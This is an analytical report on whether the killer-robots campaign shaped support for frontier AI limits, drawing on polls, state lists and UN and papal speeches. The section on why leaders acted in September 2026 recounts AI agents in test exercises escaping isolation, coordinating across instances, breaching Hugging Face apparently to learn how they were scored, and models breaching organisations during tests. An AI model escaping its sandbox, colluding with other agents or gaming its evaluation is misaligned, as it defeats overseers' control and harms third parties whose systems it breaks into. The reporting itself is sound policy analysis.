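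She and Kevin Young, also a political scientist, then tested the influence of films. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several featuring killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that neither the order of the questions nor the name "killer robots" made a significant difference overall.

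People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just answered questions about films. This link doesn't prove that the films changed their minds, because people who already worry about machines may choose to watch them. The effect of asking about films first is better evidence that films influence opinion, because the researchers randomized the order of the questions. However, it appeared only among those who had seen the most science fiction.

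With about 500 people in each group, both experiments could easily have missed a difference of four or five percentage points. But they make it unlikely that the campaign's name caused widespread alarm about weapons, and it would be odd if the name had alarmed people more about AI in general than about weapons. Young and Carpenter also measured only attitudes to weapons, so they could not tell whether science fiction fans felt the same way about other AI.

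### The nine-country study

The best evidence on how views about weapons relate to views about AI comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for the study between January and March 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction.

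People rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three did not directly involve killing: analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat and running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

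The survey also measured general attitudes, with four statements on the benefits of AI, such as economic growth, and four on its risks, including unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. Three more statements measured moral opposition to letting machines decide who dies, and others covered military force, international rules and trust in major powers.

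The automatic defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5, but the scale runs from 1 to 7.) The same Britons gave an average of 6.13 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. In Germany the averages were 4.15 for the system and 6.17 for the statement. Many people evidently accept the campaign's principle but are less strict about a particular weapon, especially one described as defensive.

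Jungherr and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how each attitude is related to support while holding the others constant. The table shows how much higher or lower support was, on the seven-point scale, for each extra point on an attitude scale.

| Attitude | Support for all six uses | Support for the automatic lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 | +0.53 |
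| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| International rules work | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| Letting machines decide to kill is immoral | −0.01 | −0.13 |

If two otherwise similar people differ by two points in how beneficial they think AI is, the more optimistic one will on average rate the military uses 0.9 points higher. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made practically no difference to support for the six uses together. It mattered for the automatic lethal system, but much less than optimism about AI did. The researchers added the separate analysis of that system later, so it was not one of their registered tests.

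The researchers expected people who saw more risks in AI to be less supportive of military AI, but found a small association in the opposite direction. They suggest that some people may think AI is dangerous and therefore want their own army to have it before an enemy does. Others may regard AI as important, for good and ill. Some respondents may also choose high numbers for most questions. Whatever the explanation, people who worry about AI do not reliably oppose its military use, which suggests that the public does not see the two concerns as one cause.

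Moral opposition to killer robots and worry about AI can be only loosely related in the study. The "variance inflation factor" for perceived risk, which measures how well the other attitudes and personal characteristics predict it, is only 1.18. This means that moral opposition and all the other variables in the model together account for roughly 15 per cent of the differences in how risky people think AI is. Many people must therefore hold one view strongly without the other.

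The survey may still underrepresent people likely to support the campaign. About 1,100 of the 9,000 respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". These respondents were more likely to be older, female and morally opposed to lethal autonomy. The researchers estimated the missing answers from each person's other responses, and got very similar results when they left these people out.

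### Support for limits on frontier AI

In the nine-country study, people also worried about AI in general. Average agreement that unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence was 5.60 out of 7 in Britain, 5.65 in France and 4.89 in China. But the researchers did not ask whether governments should test, license or pause frontier models.

In a July 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. In 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. These majorities are larger than the 52 per cent of Americans who told Ipsos in 2018 that they opposed autonomous weapons, though the questions are too different for a close comparison. People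 with very different policies in mind could also agree to "rules for AI safety".

The timing suggests that chatbots, more than the campaign, made Americans more concerned about AI. According to the Pew Research Center, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, then rose to 52 per cent in August 2023. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, whereas the campaign had been running for ten years.

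### Why a correlation would not be enough

If a poll found that people who oppose killer robots are much more likely to want limits on frontier AI, the campaign might have persuaded them about weapons first and so made them suspicious of other AI. Or they might have first become worried about AI in the workplace and then opposed its use in weapons. Jungherr and colleagues think people judge military AI largely by their experience of everyday AI, which would fit the second explanation. But they surveyed each person only once, so they cannot show which attitude came first.

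A third factor could also cause both attitudes. Someone who distrusts large institutions may not want an army to have autonomous weapons or a company to have a superintelligent model. Age could have a similar effect. In the latest Ipsos round, opposition to autonomous weapons was 54 per cent among people under 35 and 69 per cent among those aged 50 to 74. If older people are warier of new technology in general, the two views would be correlated even among people who had never heard of the campaign.

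None of these studies measured whether exposure to the campaign changes people's views on frontier AI. Horowitz, Carpenter and Young varied what people read or thought about beforehand, but asked them only about weapons. Jungherr and colleagues asked about both weapons and AI in general, but did not vary what people had seen.

### An experiment that could test it

Researchers could randomly divide a large sample into four groups. The first would read or watch the campaign's material on autonomous weapons. The second would see material of the same length about landmines, to test whether humanitarian appeals in general make people favour regulation. The third would see a warning about frontier AI, to measure how much a direct argument changes opinion. The fourth would see unrelated material.

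Everyone would then say whether they supported mandatory testing, licensing and a pause for the most capable general-purpose models. These questions would not mention weapons. Respondents would also choose which danger from AI should be governments' first priority. If the pathway view is right, the first group would support these limits more than the second and fourth groups. If the confinement view is right, the first group would put weapons first and support limits on other AI no more than people who had not seen the material, and perhaps less. If the groups gave the same answers, that would favour the no-effect view.

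Researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or more than 6,000 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 55 per cent. They should also question everyone again a few weeks later, since the effect of one video may fade quickly. Some participants should hear the argument that rival countries will build the models anyway, because Horowitz's work suggests that support might not last once people hear it.

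Even a well-run experiment would measure only how a few minutes of campaign material affects people today. Many of them will have seen killer robots in the news for years, and any effect of that coverage would be present in all four groups.

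## Do the states that want a weapons treaty also back limits on frontier AI?

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the Review Conference in November 2026 with a proposal to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Two months earlier, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had called for control of the most advanced AI models. Of those seven states, only Ireland was on the first list of signatories to that call.

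If the weapons campaign had taught governments to worry about AI in general, its most active supporters should have been among the first to sign. But seven is a very small group, and a government can have many reasons for not signing. A better test is to compare longer lists of states and look at what their governments have said.

### What the leaders asked for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the text in New York on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Heads of state or government signed for 17 of the 20 countries: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders left the call open for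 others to join, so the list may have grown.

According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

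These are limits on frontier AI, but mild ones. The proposed institution would respond to a dangerous new ability by calling a meeting. The leaders also addressed their request for testing to companies, which cannot make a rule mandatory for their rivals. The Jakarta Post described the leaders as urging "binding safety measures", but the text does not go that far. The call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, so a government could sign it without passing a law.

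### Why they acted in September

The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The best-known case began in July, when OpenAI was running hacking exercises to test AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

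METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the exercise was scored. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta reported a similar case, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

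Governments did not make a joint appeal straight away. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the company, put the chance of that above 10 per cent. Within days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were calling for slower development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad by 16 September. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that he told the Norwegian newspaper VG he had launched the initiative in response to concerns from people at AI companies. The leaders' evidence was the hacking incidents, but the warnings from inside the industry probably determined when they made the appeal.

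Neither the incidents nor the warnings came from the campaign against autonomous weapons. The leaders did not mention the Zaporizhzhia attack, in which an autonomous weapon apparently killed civilians, although The New York Times had already published an investigation of it in late August.

### Did the leaders mention weapons?

The call does not mention weapons, armed conflict, humanitarian law or the talks in Geneva. The leaders wrote that countries and companies must develop and use AI "in line with international law", which includes the laws of war but also human rights law and everything else states have agreed to.

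They also wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but they had a different problem in mind from the campaign, which uses similar words to demand meaningful human control. The campaign wants a commander to understand a weapon well enough to judge each attack. The leaders were worried about models that get around the people testing them, which a model can do without anyone planning an attack.

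Like an autonomous weapon, the agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked a target that no human had chosen for them. But they used no physical force and there was no war, so the laws of war did not apply. The kind of treaty diplomats were discussing in Geneva would not have covered them either.

Støre did compare AI companies to arms makers. Digi.no reports that he told the news agency NTB the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. This is grafting, since he presented control of AI companies as an extension of the control governments already have over arms makers. But his point was about dangerous industries in general, and it would have worked just as well if there had been no campaign against killer robots.

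His model for the new institution was the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to A News. The agency inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to make bombs. That precedent suits frontier AI better than a weapons treaty without inspections would, because a general-purpose model, like a reactor, has peaceful uses that governments want to keep.

Støre was also Norway's foreign minister when it launched the Oslo Process, which led to the ban on cluster munitions. That experience may have made him more willing to start an initiative with a few like-minded states instead of waiting for the great powers. If so, the influence came from a campaign that predates the one against autonomous weapons. He is not reported to have made the connection himself.

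### Comparing the lists

In the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Those 98 are about half of the UN's 193 members. If support for a weapons treaty were unrelated to support for the leaders' call, about ten of the 20 countries that signed the call would be among the 98. Chance alone would seldom produce 15 or more, or five or fewer.

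The actual number is probably between four and 14. Ireland, Kazakhstan and Moldova co-sponsored the 2025 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). South Africa belongs to the African Group, which declared support for a binding instrument in March 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

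Six other signatories are less likely to be on the campaign's count. The campaign described the positions of Canada, Spain and Türkiye as unclear, according to dnoticias.pt's *Portugal e mais 97 países apoiam tratado que limite armas autónomas* (2026). Fleck's *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which uses the campaign's monitoring data, lists Australia and Estonia among 12 countries opposed to a treaty in January. Germany wanted a non-binding agreement, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Even if the remaining ten signatories were all on the count, the total would be only 14.

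The upper limit is uncertain because the same Guardian report describes European and NATO states in general as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. If the campaign counted Germany and Estonia, the total could reach 16, which would suggest a link. The 98 is also a loose category. It covers both "firm support" for a binding instrument and openness to one, and it includes France, which the Guardian listed among the opponents. Both sides could probably claim France because, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, it was promoting a hybrid of binding and non-binding measures.

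Narrower lists identify the committed states more reliably. About 10 per cent of UN members were among the first to sign the leaders' call. If the two subjects were unrelated, about one in ten states on any other list would be among those first signatories.

| Group of states | UN members in the group | Signed the call at first publication | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed weapons negotiations in November 2026 | 7 | 1 (Ireland) | 0.7 |
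| Co-sponsored the 2025 weapons resolution | 30 | 3 (Ireland, Kazakhstan, Moldova) | 3.1 |
| Called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, in Human Rights Watch's count | 28 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Opposed a weapons treaty in January 2026 | 12 | 2 (Australia, Estonia) | 1.2 |

The co-sponsors signed the call at almost the same rate as UN members in general. The third group is the 30 countries that Human Rights Watch lists as having called for a ban since 2013. Two of them, the Holy See and Palestine, are not full UN members, and none of the other 28 signed. If support for the two causes were unrelated, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of none signing.

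But 15 of those 28 are in Latin America, where no country signed the call. Chance alone would leave the other 13 without a signatory about one time in five. The gap is therefore better evidence of where Støre and Stubb found support than of what people who oppose autonomous weapons think of frontier AI.

With numbers this small, the comparison could reveal a strong link, such as co-sponsors of the weapons resolution being three times as likely as other states to sign the call, but it could easily miss a modest one. The countries also did not decide independently. Six of the 20 are Nordic or Baltic neighbours that consult each other constantly, so they provide less evidence than six unrelated governments would.

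The overlap would look much larger if it were measured by a less demanding commitment on weapons. None of the 20 signatories was among the five states that voted against the October 2026 weapons resolution. But 163 states voted for it, so supporting it does little to distinguish one state from another.

The timing of support for a weapons treaty also suggests that the two issues moved separately. Of the 76 states that were ready by September to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva experts' text, 72 had said so by March, according to Automated Decision Research. Only four more joined at the experts' final session, after the July hacking incidents had alarmed many leaders about frontier AI. Fewer states were left to persuade by then, and the session lasted only a week, but the incidents did not lead to a surge of support for a treaty.

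### Why governments backed one and not the other

Ireland is the only country that took a prominent part in both efforts. It was one of the seven that proposed weapons negotiations, and its prime minister, Micheál Martin, signed the call. Kazakhstan and Moldova also supported both, though neither led the work on weapons. If the campaign had led a group of governments to see the two issues as parts of one problem, more than three would probably have supported both.

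Several American allies wanted oversight of frontier AI but not a weapons treaty. The call for oversight is not binding, and these governments also tend to prefer non-binding agreements on weapons, so they may object to treaties rather than to rules about AI.

The two commitments also burden different groups. A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict a government's own army, while testing of frontier models would mostly burden a few companies in the United States and China. Estonia, which borders Russia, has good reasons to want drones that keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and it loses nothing by asking a company in California to test its products. The list did not include the countries where the leading AI companies are based, or Britain and France, which have prominent AI laboratories of their own.

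Governments that want limits on AI models do not always support limits on weapons. Finland, Estonia and Latvia all asked for limits on AI models less than a year after leaving the Ottawa Convention, the humanitarian landmine ban on which the campaign modelled itself. Finland left in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia, a few weeks after Estonia and Latvia. Its president, Alexander Stubb, later helped to launch the call for AI limits, and he and the prime minister both signed it.

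Türkiye's positions are the hardest to reconcile. Its delegate in Geneva insisted on a loose reading of human control and ruled out any duty to share source code. Less than three weeks later, its foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, signed a statement that AI must remain under human control and that independent evaluators need enough access to assess the risks. Türkiye makes the Kargu-2 drone but has no frontier AI company, which may explain most of the difference.

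Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support without referring to war. He wrote that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation", according to The Straits Times. The same argument could be made for a weapons treaty or for cooperation on pandemics.

Many of the Latin American, African and Pacific countries that champion a weapons treaty did not sign, possibly because their AI diplomacy has often been about getting access to the technology. At a summit in Brazil in July 2025, leaders of the BRICS group of large emerging economies called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and emphasised development and the needs of poorer countries in their *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A government with those priorities might suspect that testing rules written mainly in Europe would keep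 its own companies out of the market.

Støre and Stubb seem to have anticipated this. They wrote that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and they called for scientific capacity in every region. South Africa, a BRICS member, and Kenya both signed, so an interest in access evidently doesn't rule out support for oversight.

Not signing also doesn't mean a state refused. The leaders put the call together within about two weeks, so Brazil, Mexico or Panama may not have had time to consider it. Three of the Pacific island states that co-sponsored the weapons resolution (Kiribati, Tonga and Vanuatu) have tiny foreign ministries, and frontier AI may not be a priority for them.

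Austria and Belgium did not sign either, but they already have stricter rules under the EU's AI Act than the leaders proposed. The same is true of France, Italy and Portugal, which the campaign counted among the 98. Ursula von der Leyen's signature for the European Commission doesn't commit these governments, but they had little reason to ask for testing they had already made compulsory. Counting EU membership as support for limits on frontier AI would make the overlap between the two lists much larger, but that support came from EU product regulation.

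### The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel

None of these five countries was among the first signatories, and only China was on the campaign's count.

| Country | On a binding weapons treaty | On oversight of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers a non-binding text | Did not sign; favours voluntary commitments and talks with China |
| Russia | Opposes any negotiations | Did not sign |
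| China | Counted in favour, but abstained in the October vote | Did not sign; in talks with the United States |
| India | Opposed in January, unclear in November | Did not sign |
| Israel | Opposed; voted against the October resolution | Did not sign |

The United States has been fairly consistent in resisting binding rules on both autonomous weapons and frontier AI. Two days before the call came out, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post. A week after it, he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord. In Geneva, the United States reportedly proposed that any weapons negotiations run for five years, while the ICRC and non-governmental organisations wanted them to take one.

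According to Antena 3, diplomats told the Guardian that American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept, while Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks. Russia wanted the expert discussions to continue as before, without negotiations. It has been more cooperative on civilian AI, at least when nothing was binding, and backed the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2024.

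India's position on weapons may be softening, since in November the campaign no longer described it as an opponent. Israel's has not changed since 2018, when it said it could not support a new treaty. That neither country signed is weak evidence of their views on frontier AI, because a government can have reasons other than disagreement for not signing.

The United States and China were also discussing AI directly. Their officials met the day before the call came out to discuss a channel for raising concerns, and Axios reported on 25 September that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". In November American delegates told the conference in Geneva that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons at their meetings that week. The two most important countries for both subjects are thus raising them with each other, but the agreement on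 a dialogue came from concern about advanced AI, not from the weapons talks.

China's inclusion among the 98 is weak evidence that it would support limits on frontier AI. Human Rights Watch reports that China has called for a treaty banning the use of lethal autonomous weapons but not their development or production. It found this unsurprising, since China is among the countries most advanced in pursuing such weapons. Limits on frontier AI mainly restrict development and release, the stages that China wants to leave unrestricted even for weapons.

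## How did the UN Secretary-General link the treaty to AI governance?

António Guterres, UN Secretary-General since January 2017, has asked governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons and, more recently, for oversight of the most capable AI models. If the weapons campaign made it easier to seek limits on frontier AI through the UN, his speeches are one of the most likely places to find evidence of it. He has sometimes linked the two subjects, but he has usually discussed them separately or listed both among the dangers of new technology.

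| When | Document or speech | How weapons and general AI appear |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | First calls for a ban | In one list in a speech, weapons alone in a message to the CCW experts |
| July 2023 | Remarks to the Security Council | Briefly in one argument, with the weapons principles as a starting point |
| July 2023 | New Agenda for Peace | In one list, mostly about security |
| October 2023 | First joint appeal with the ICRC | Weapons, with advances in AI as a reason to hurry |
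| 2024 | Report on autonomous weapons | Weapons alone |
| August 2026 | Second joint appeal with the ICRC | Weapons alone |
| September 2026 | Welcome of the leaders' call on frontier AI | General AI alone |
| 24 November 2026 | Remarks to the Security Council | Both in one speech, linked mainly by accountability |

### The weapons principles as an "entry point"

Guterres began calling for a ban in 2018. At a technology conference in Lisbon that November, he named autonomous weapons among the dangers of new technology, along with lost jobs and the misuse of the internet. The following March he sent the CCW's expert group a message about these weapons alone. He described machines that choose targets and take lives as "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", and has used those words ever since.

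He made a clearer connection on 18 July 2023, when Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) wanted a new UN body to help govern the technology, and told the Council that governments already had "entry points". The first he named was the CCW's guiding principles on autonomous weapons.

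This is the closest any UN leader has come to the pathway view, and it resembles Aguirre's idea of a precedent. But Guterres also named UNESCO's recommendations on the ethics of AI, UN advice on terrorists' use of AI, and a series of UN technology summits. He did not explain how principles about responsibility for weapons would help regulate a general-purpose model. As models for the new body, he suggested the agencies that inspect nuclear plants and set aviation rules, and the panel that assesses climate science, none of which came from humanitarian campaigning.

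He also said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field, and people could move AI tools around the world with little trace, unlike nuclear material or chemical agents. These are good reasons to doubt that a weapons treaty would be much of a model for limits on frontier AI.

Two days after the debate, Guterres published the New Agenda for Peace, a policy brief on international security. In it, he called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 prohibiting autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. The campaign quoted this deadline for the next three years. The CCW's next Review Conference and the end of Guterres's term were also due in 2026.

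The Secretary-General told the Council that the brief would also recommend national strategies on the responsible use of AI, international rules for its military applications, and a global framework for its use in counter-terrorism. These recommendations covered more than weapons but did not include testing or licensing frontier models.

### The appeals with the Red Cross

In October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed for the treaty in *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*. They called the "autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral line that people must not cross. They also wanted to ban weapons with unpredictable effects, and considered it unacceptably dangerous to let machine learning control a weapon because such software "writes itself".

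Guterres and Spoljaric pointed out that the scientists and industry leaders behind recent advances had been "sounding the alarm". They did not say which warnings they meant, but five months earlier the heads of three leading AI laboratories had signed the statement on extinction. In July Guterres had told the Security Council that AI's creators were warning of existential risks. So he was probably using concern about general AI to support the weapons treaty, whereas the pathway view predicts influence in the opposite direction.

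The appeal also argued that, to harness new technologies for good, people "must first address the most urgent risks". A supporter of the pathway view could read this as making weapons a first step towards wider rules, while a supporter of the confinement view could read it as putting weapons ahead of everything else. But Guterres did not wait for a weapons treaty before working on AI more generally, and later that month he appointed an advisory board to study how to govern it.

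The General Assembly then asked him for a report on governments' views about autonomous weapons, which he published in 2024. He repeated the 2026 deadline and warned that time was running out for preventive action. The report covered only weapons because that was what the Assembly had asked about.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, shortly before the CCW experts' last session. They warned that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing the moral line they had drawn in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They thought the gap between what the technology could do and what the rules restricted had widened, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Risks Have Intensified'*. They also urged states not to waste the careful work of the past three years, according to Arslan's report for Turkey's state news agency,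 *BM ve Kızılhaç, otonom silah sistemlerine yasak ve kısıtlamalar getirme çağrısını yineledi* (2026).

In 2023 they wanted states to finish negotiating by 2026, but with four months left they were asking them only to start. The November Review Conference did not agree even to that. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had produced no "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate.

### Frontier AI in the autumn of 2026

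By September, warnings from inside the AI industry were in the news, and Guterres spoke much more forcefully about general AI. At a press conference on 16 September he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said voluntary pauses that were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem. He supported an international summit on AI "at the right moment", as Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports, but thought there was no time to prepare one for the following week, when world leaders would be in New York.

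Five days later he welcomed the leaders' call for control of frontier models. In posts quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), he emphasised the proposed international institution, which was similar to the body he had supported in 2023. He did not mention autonomous weapons, although he had appealed for a treaty on them less than four weeks earlier.

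On 16 November, the Secretary-General addressed the Review Conference by video, using the campaign's language. "Even war has limits," he told the delegates, urging them to ban and restrict "these merciless weapons" and protect civilians. He considered the experts' text a strong foundation for negotiations, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*.

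Guterres discussed both subjects at length on 24 November, the week after the conference, in another Security Council debate. He asked governments to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and on ways to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He then described three dangers to peace: AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race over the technology. In discussing the battlefield, he repeated his call for urgent negotiations on autonomous weapons.

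In the speech, the Secretary-General treated the subjects as related but proposed separate remedies. He wanted a binding instrument for autonomous weapons. For frontier AI, he wanted countries to use the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue to work towards a shared framework for managing risk. He did not suggest that the treaty would make the framework easier to agree on.

### Human control and accountability

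Guterres's best-known principle is that people must keep control over life-and-death decisions. He has applied it to both nuclear and autonomous weapons, and it could also apply to AI that recommends targets. It might seem to cover frontier AI too, because the leaders whose call he welcomed also demanded human control.

"Human control" means different things in the debates over autonomous weapons and frontier AI. On the day of the leaders' call, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the loss of human control over AI. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2017 letter on weapons and now co-chairs the panel, explained that people can lose control of an AI system if its goals conflict with their intentions and its abilities and environment allow it to pursue those goals, according to WAM's *غوتيريش يرحب بإطلاق مبادرة دولية لضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. An officer could personally approve every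 strike, as Guterres wants, while the model advising the officer hid its activity from the company that made it. A model that always followed instructions could also choose targets for an army that told it to.

Accountability is a better link between the Secretary-General's calls for a weapons treaty and for AI governance. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that in his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, he said the danger was "technology without accountability". Radio Generation's *UN chief calls for ban on autonomous weapons without human control* (2026) attributes much the same argument about weapons to him. In November he told the Security Council that the answer to an unlawful killing must never be "the algorithm did it", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on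 autonomous weapons*. He also urged technology companies to recognise that they might be legally responsible when their products contributed to violations of the laws of war or human rights.

The campaign has long argued that nobody would be held accountable for a robot's mistakes. Guterres extended this concern to the companies that build frontier models, which a weapons treaty would mostly not cover. He wants to prohibit weapons that operate without human control, but for AI companies he cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which governments regulate and allow to grow.

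According to WAM, the panel looked at safety practices from aviation and medicine, such as incident reports and independent audits, and warned that they might not be enough as autonomous systems became more capable and harder to monitor.

### What the UN did with these ideas

Governments took up both of Guterres's causes in the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, but did not connect the two. In the section on peace and security, they called for urgent talks to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons but left out his 2026 deadline. In an annex on digital technology, they promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

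The General Assembly limited both bodies to the "non-military domain" when it created them in 2025, so no UN body has a mandate to pursue the connection the Secretary-General suggested in 2023. The CCW's parties also pay for its meetings separately, so a budget for general AI would not have helped in 2017, when the experts had to cancel their first session because of unpaid contributions.

Guterres got further with general AI than with weapons, even though the weapons talks began nine years earlier, partly because he asked for less. Business Standard reports that the Assembly established the panel at his request. The panel can only advise, and no country had to give up an AI model or a weapon to create it. In 2023 he had mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model, but the following year his advisory board decided not to recommend such an agency yet. Some of the governments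 behind the leaders' call returned to the idea only after the hacking incidents of July 2026.

### The ICRC, the human rights chief and the pope

The ICRC shares Guterres's position on autonomous weapons but has stayed out of the debate over frontier models. At the Security Council debate in November, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, insisted that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. This principle covers any military use of a frontier model, so it is broader than a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it applies only to armed conflict, the organisation's field.

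The ICRC's weapons specialist Laurent Gisel said that regulating autonomous weapons had "taken on new urgency" because of progress in AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). As in the joint appeals, the ICRC cites AI as a reason for the treaty but does not present the treaty as a way to regulate AI.

Shortly before the Review Conference, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, argued that governments could best protect the right to life by prohibiting the development or use of autonomous weapons that target people, according to Common Dreams. His appeal concerned weapons, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that releases a model able to help an amateur make a pathogen, because human rights law also obliges governments to protect people from private companies.

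Pope Leo XIV has linked autonomous weapons to AI governance more closely than Guterres has. In May 2026 he devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, mainly to AI. He urged governments to slow and closely regulate AI development, and said at the encyclical's launch that some autonomous weapons were "practically beyond any human reach to govern them", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (2026). Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the launch that AI laboratories worked under pressures that could conflict with "doing the right thing".

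The pope gave his clearest argument on 30 October, at a Vatican meeting on the future of AI. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports him saying that decisions affecting "human life, freedom, and the use of force" must remain subject to informed and responsible human oversight, and that AI must therefore be "disarmed". He asked the states meeting in Geneva to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In the same speech, he called for common rules and independent oversight of how people develop and use AI in general. *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (El Diario de Sonora, 2026) reports that he also opposed giving AI systems legal personality, because victims would then face "a faceless entity" instead of a responsible person.

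Here the principle that people must answer for serious decisions supports both a weapons ban and rules for civilian AI. It would cover a drone as well as a system that denies someone parole. A frontier model that nobody has used has made no decisions, but the pope also said that a reliable system was worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences people could not foresee or control. That is a reason to test models before release and perhaps to stop making them more powerful.

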